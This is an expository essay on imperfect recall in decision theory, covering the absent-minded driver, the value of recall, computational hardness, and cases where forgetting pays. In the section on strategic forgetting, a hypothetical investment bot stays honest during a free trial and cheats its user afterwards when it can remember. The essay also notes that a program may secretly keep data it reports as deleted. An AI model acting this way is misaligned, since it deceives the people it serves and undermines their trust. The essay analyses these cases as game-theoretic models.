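The driver can average at most 4/3 with his coin, whatever theory of belief or choice he follows. If he could remember whether he had passed an exit, he would get home every time and earn 4, three times as much. With neither memory nor coin he earns 1, so forgetting lowers his payoff by 3. The coin recovers 1/3, a ninth of that loss.

### Home at the seventeenth exit

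A coin does worse the more there is to remember. Suppose home is at the last of n identical exits and is worth 1, while the other exits and the motel are worth 0. The driver has to continue n − 1 times and then leave, so his planned payoff is

pⁿ⁻¹(1 − p).

The slope of this function is pⁿ⁻²(n − 1 − np), which is positive when p is below (n − 1)/n and negative when it is above. The best p is therefore (n − 1)/n, with a planned payoff of

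(1/n)(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹.

As n grows, the second factor falls towards 1/e, about 0.37, so the payoff is roughly 1/(en). With memory, he gets home every time, whatever n is.

| Exits | Best p | Chance of getting home | Payoff with memory ÷ payoff with coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 25% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 14.8% | 6.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 3.9% | 25.8 |
| 17 | 0.94 | 2.2% | 44.8 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.37% | 270 |

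With 17 exits, the driver gets home only if he passes exactly 16 before leaving. On an endless highway, the best coin would take him past 16 exits on average, but the number would vary widely from one journey to the next, with a standard deviation of about 16.5.

If home is worth 4 and the motel 1, as in the original story, the planned payoff is pⁿ⁻¹(4 − 3p). With three exits, the best p is 8/9, which gives a payoff of 1.05. With four or more, the driver does best to drive to the motel every time, so the coin no longer helps him.

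Randomness replaces memory much better when acts have to differ but their order doesn't matter. Many encryption schemes need a *nonce*, a number that the sender uses only once with a given key. If a nonce repeats, an attacker may be able to read or forge messages. The sender can take nonces from a counter, but a counter is a form of memory and can fail. For example, someone may restore the computer from an old backup, or several machines may share a key without sharing a count. For GCM-SIV, a scheme meant partly for such situations, the cryptography research group CFRG recommends choosing nonces at random.

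A typical nonce has 96 bits, so there are 2⁹⁶ possible values. After about 4 billion (2³²) messages, the chance that any two random nonces match is about 1 in 8.6 billion. The driver has two acts to draw from, and he needs them in a particular order.

### The value of recall

In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) define the value of recall as what a player earns with perfect recall divided by what the same player earns without it. For a single agent, they mostly compare the payoffs of the best plan in each case. The driver's best plan earns 4 with perfect recall and 4/3 on average without it, so the value of recall is 3.

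The value of recall is what the agent gains from getting back only what he once knew. Two decision points stay in the same information set if he had the same experience on the way to both, and are separated otherwise. In one example, an agent earns 2/3 without recall, 3/2 with it, and 2 if he can also see a chance move he had never seen. Only the rise from 2/3 to 3/2 counts as the value of recall, because seeing the chance move gives him new information.

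Berker and colleagues acknowledge that this boundary depends on how one draws the tree. Suppose we add a step before each decision where the agent sees exactly where he is, has only one option, and then forgets what he saw. These steps don't let him achieve anything new, but perfect recall would now give him perfect information, because he would remember what he saw.

The ratio also depends on where the utility scale starts. If we add 1 to each of the driver's payoffs, as in the experiments with payoffs of 1, 5 and 2, his preferences stay the same but the ratio falls from 3 to 15/7, or about 2.1. The difference between his expected payoffs with and without the memory is 8/3 on either scale.

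When an agent plays alone, forgetting can lower the best planned payoff only if the tree contains absentmindedness or chance moves. Without either, the agent can pick the best ending and plan the acts that lead to it, because no path requires two different acts at the same information set. The agent who forgets whether she went left or right can still plan to go right twice and get her payoff of 2.

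To put an upper bound on the harm from absentmindedness, Berker and colleagues consider each ending in turn and have the agent choose each act with a probability equal to its share of the acts on the path to that ending. The path home contains one "continue" and one "leave", so the driver tosses a fair coin at each exit and gets home with probability 1/4. Home is worth 4, so his expected payoff is at least 1. The path to the motel contains only "continue", so he always continues and gets 1. With his best plan he therefore earns at least 1 on average, and he can't earn more than 4 even with perfect memory, so the value of recall is at most 4.

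With nonnegative payoffs on the driver's tree, memory can multiply his best expected payoff by at most 4. It reaches 4 when only home is worth anything. Here the figure is 3, because the driver using the best coin sometimes gets home and sometimes ends up at the motel, and both have value. The same method gives a formula for his chance of getting home when there are n exits.

Choosing by coin works worst on paths that use both acts equally often. Berker and colleagues describe a player called Lenny who has to choose left for the first half of n rounds and right for the second half, with his memory wiped after each round. If he makes one mistake, the game ends and he gets nothing. His best strategy is to flip a fair coin each round, which succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. With ten rounds that is about 0.1%, compared with 3.9% for a driver with ten exits, who needs nine acts of one kind and one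 of the other.

Chance moves cause a different kind of loss. Another player, Dory, sees chance pick one of n options, names it, forgets it and has to name it again. She gets a payoff of 1 if she is right both times. She always succeeds with memory, but succeeds with probability 1/n without it. Flipping a coin doesn't help her, just as it doesn't help the agent in the match-nature game. Berker and colleagues prove that in trees with both absentmindedness and chance moves, the value of recall is at most the product of two such bounds.

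The value of recall is never below 1 for a lone agent who follows a best plan, because she can ignore anything she remembers. But an agent who checks only one decision at a time may settle on a bad plan once she has more memory. In one example, a player earns 1 by going left twice, and without recall this is the only plan that passes the check. With recall, she can also settle on going right and then left, which earns almost nothing. Going left first looks no better, because she plans to go right after that. Changing only that later move looks pointless too, because she never reaches it. Berker and colleagues remove such plans by making the agent consider what she would do at every point she could have reached.

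### How hard it is to find the best plan

The driver can find his best rule with a little algebra. In general, an agent with imperfect recall may face a very hard calculation.

Computer scientists usually ask whether some rule earns at least a given target. With perfect recall, an algorithm can answer this in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Tewolde and colleagues prove that with imperfect recall the question is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. These are the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof of a "yes" answer. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer the question for every tree in polynomial time.

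The problem is NP-hard even for trees of depth three with one information set, if the agent has enough acts to choose from. It is also NP-hard without absentmindedness, for trees of depth three with three acts at each information set.

Absentmindedness still affects the complexity of the exact problem. Without it, some pure rule is best, and a computer can quickly check what a pure rule earns. The problem is therefore in NP, and because it is also NP-hard, it is NP-complete. Gimbert and colleagues show that with absentmindedness the problem is complete for the class ∃ℝ, which contains the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. ∃ℝ includes all of NP and may be larger.

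The best probability can be irrational. Suppose a driver has three exits, the second and third are worth 1, and everything else is worth 0. If he continues at each exit with probability p, his planned payoff is p(1 − p) + p²(1 − p) = p − p³, which is highest at p = 1/√3.

Finding an approximate answer is also hard. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games*, when payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it is NP-complete to distinguish trees in which some rule reaches the target from trees in which every rule misses it by at least a fixed margin, for any such margin below 1/8. Tewolde and colleagues also consider methods that get within any chosen error of the best payoff, in time polynomial in both the size of the tree and 1 divided by that error. Even for trees of depth three with one information set, no such method exists unless NP = ZPP, where ZPP is the class of problems that randomised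 algorithms can solve without error in polynomial time on average.

These results concern the worst cases, and some kinds of forgetting are easier to handle. One is A-loss recall, which has polynomial-time algorithms that Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) build on in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*. An agent with A-loss recall is not absent-minded, and she confuses two histories only because she has forgotten one of her own acts. This resembles the limited forgetting in Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem on time consistency.

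*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* reports how several algorithms performed on 61 test problems. Some of these resemble a game of Battleship in which the player remembers hits but forgets misses, much as a medical service might have to delete its data on people found unsuitable as blood donors. A commercial solver that guarantees the best plan finished only 28% of the problems. Other methods look for a plan that no small change would improve. One of them, a version of regret matching that shifts probability towards acts that would have earned more, finished 90%. On the listed problems that the commercial solver finished, these methods found equally good plans, but on some other problems they settle on a plan far worse than the best.

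The driver's planned payoff can be written as 4/3 minus a square, so he can't average more than 4/3, whatever the bias of the coin he uses to decide. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* applies the same idea to larger problems by searching for sums of squares that prove similar limits on the payoff.

An agent who can add only a little memory also has to decide where to use it. Berker and colleagues show that it is NP-hard to choose the best information sets to split when only a fixed number of splits is allowed. The problem remains NP-hard even for someone who can instantly look up the best payoff of any tree.

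### When it pays to be known to forget

With other players involved, memory can make its owner poorer. Berker and colleagues describe Alice, who is thinking of letting an investment bot called Bobble manage her money after a free trial. If she walks away, she gets 0.1 and Bobble gets 0. If Bobble cheats during the trial, she gets 0.2 and it gets 0. If it is honest throughout, she gets 1 and it gets 2. If it is honest during the trial and cheats afterwards, she gets 0 and it gets 3. (The small payoffs of 0.1 and 0.2 can be any small amount and its double.)

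Suppose Bobble can't tell whether the trial is over. Once Alice trusts it, Bobble is like an absent-minded driver with payoffs of 0, 3 and 2. The first two average 1.5, which is less than 2, so Bobble does best to be honest every time. Alice can work this out, so she trusts it, and she earns 1 while Bobble earns 2.

With a memory, Bobble would be honest during the trial and cheat afterwards if Alice trusted it. She foresees this and walks away, so Bobble's payoff falls from 2 to 0 and hers from 1 to 0.1.

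In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) study players who can choose to forget and let others see them do it. In an example they credit to Wei Dai, a pharmacist sells to the same customer on two days. The customer wants one pill each day and values it the same on both days. The pharmacist knows only that this value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

If the pharmacist remembers the first day, he charges 0.30 on that day. A customer who buys shows that he values the pill highly, so the pharmacist charges him 0.60 on the second day. If a customer refuses, the pharmacist offers him 0.30 again. Someone who values the pill at 0.50 would gain 0.20 by buying on the first day, but would not buy at 0.60 on the second. He would gain the same 0.20 by waiting, so he has no reason to buy at once. Only customers who value the pill at 0.60 or more buy on the first day.

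These customers make up 40% of the total and pay 0.90 over the two days. Another 30% buy only on the second day, for 0.30, and the rest never buy. The pharmacist's average revenue is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.45. (Schlegel and Sun print the two weights the wrong way round, but their total is correct.)

If the pharmacist forgets his customers overnight, he charges 0.50 on both days. Buying now reveals nothing he can use later, so everyone who values the pill at 0.50 or more buys twice. Half of the customers pay 1 in total, so he earns an average of 0.50 per customer. Forgetting earns him 0.05 more but lowers the customer's average gain from 0.325 to 0.25, whereas Alice and Bobble both gain from Bobble's bad memory.

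Memory hurts the agents in these examples only when others know about it, so the examples are consistent with the result that a lone agent's best planned payoff can't fall when he remembers more. If Alice wrongly believed that Bobble was forgetful, she would trust it, and it could cheat after the trial and get 3. If the customer wrongly believed that the pharmacist would forget him, the pharmacist could charge 0.50 on the first day and offer the pill for 0.25 on the second to anyone who had refused. Half of those people would accept, raising his average revenue by 0.0625.

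| Player | Known to forget | Secretly remembers | Known to remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bobble | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Pharmacist | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.45 |

Memory is an advantage unless another player knows about it and responds, in which case it does harm. The driver faces no other player, so no one else can respond to what he remembers.

The pharmacist wouldn't have to forget if he could make a binding promise to charge 0.50 on both days. Without one, once he has learned what a customer will pay, he wants to use that knowledge. Laussel, Long and Resende (2020), in *The curse of knowledge*, find a similar effect in a model where a monopolist can group customers by their purchase history. The monopolist earns more by not collecting this information and charging everyone the same constant price. If it does collect the information, it earns less the sooner it can change its prices.

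Forgetting can replace a promise only if others believe the forgetting is real. A customer cannot check what a pharmacist remembers, and a computer program may keep a hidden copy of data it reports as deleted. Schlegel and Sun suggest running such programs in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a computer's hardware that let outsiders verify which program is running. They acknowledge that researchers have found ways to extract information from these areas.

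With this technology, a buyer could inspect a secret before paying for it and forget it if he declined. Sellers would then be more willing to show him what they had.

Whether forgetting helps may also depend on who else forgets. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a gang extorts money from a different business each day and kills owners who offer too little, so that later owners will be afraid to do the same. An owner who alone forgets the earlier killings gains nothing, because the gang still wants to frighten the others. But if the gang sees all the owners forget together, and the owners won't learn of later killings either, the gang has no reputation to protect. The owners can then make low offers, and a gang that cares only about money will accept them.
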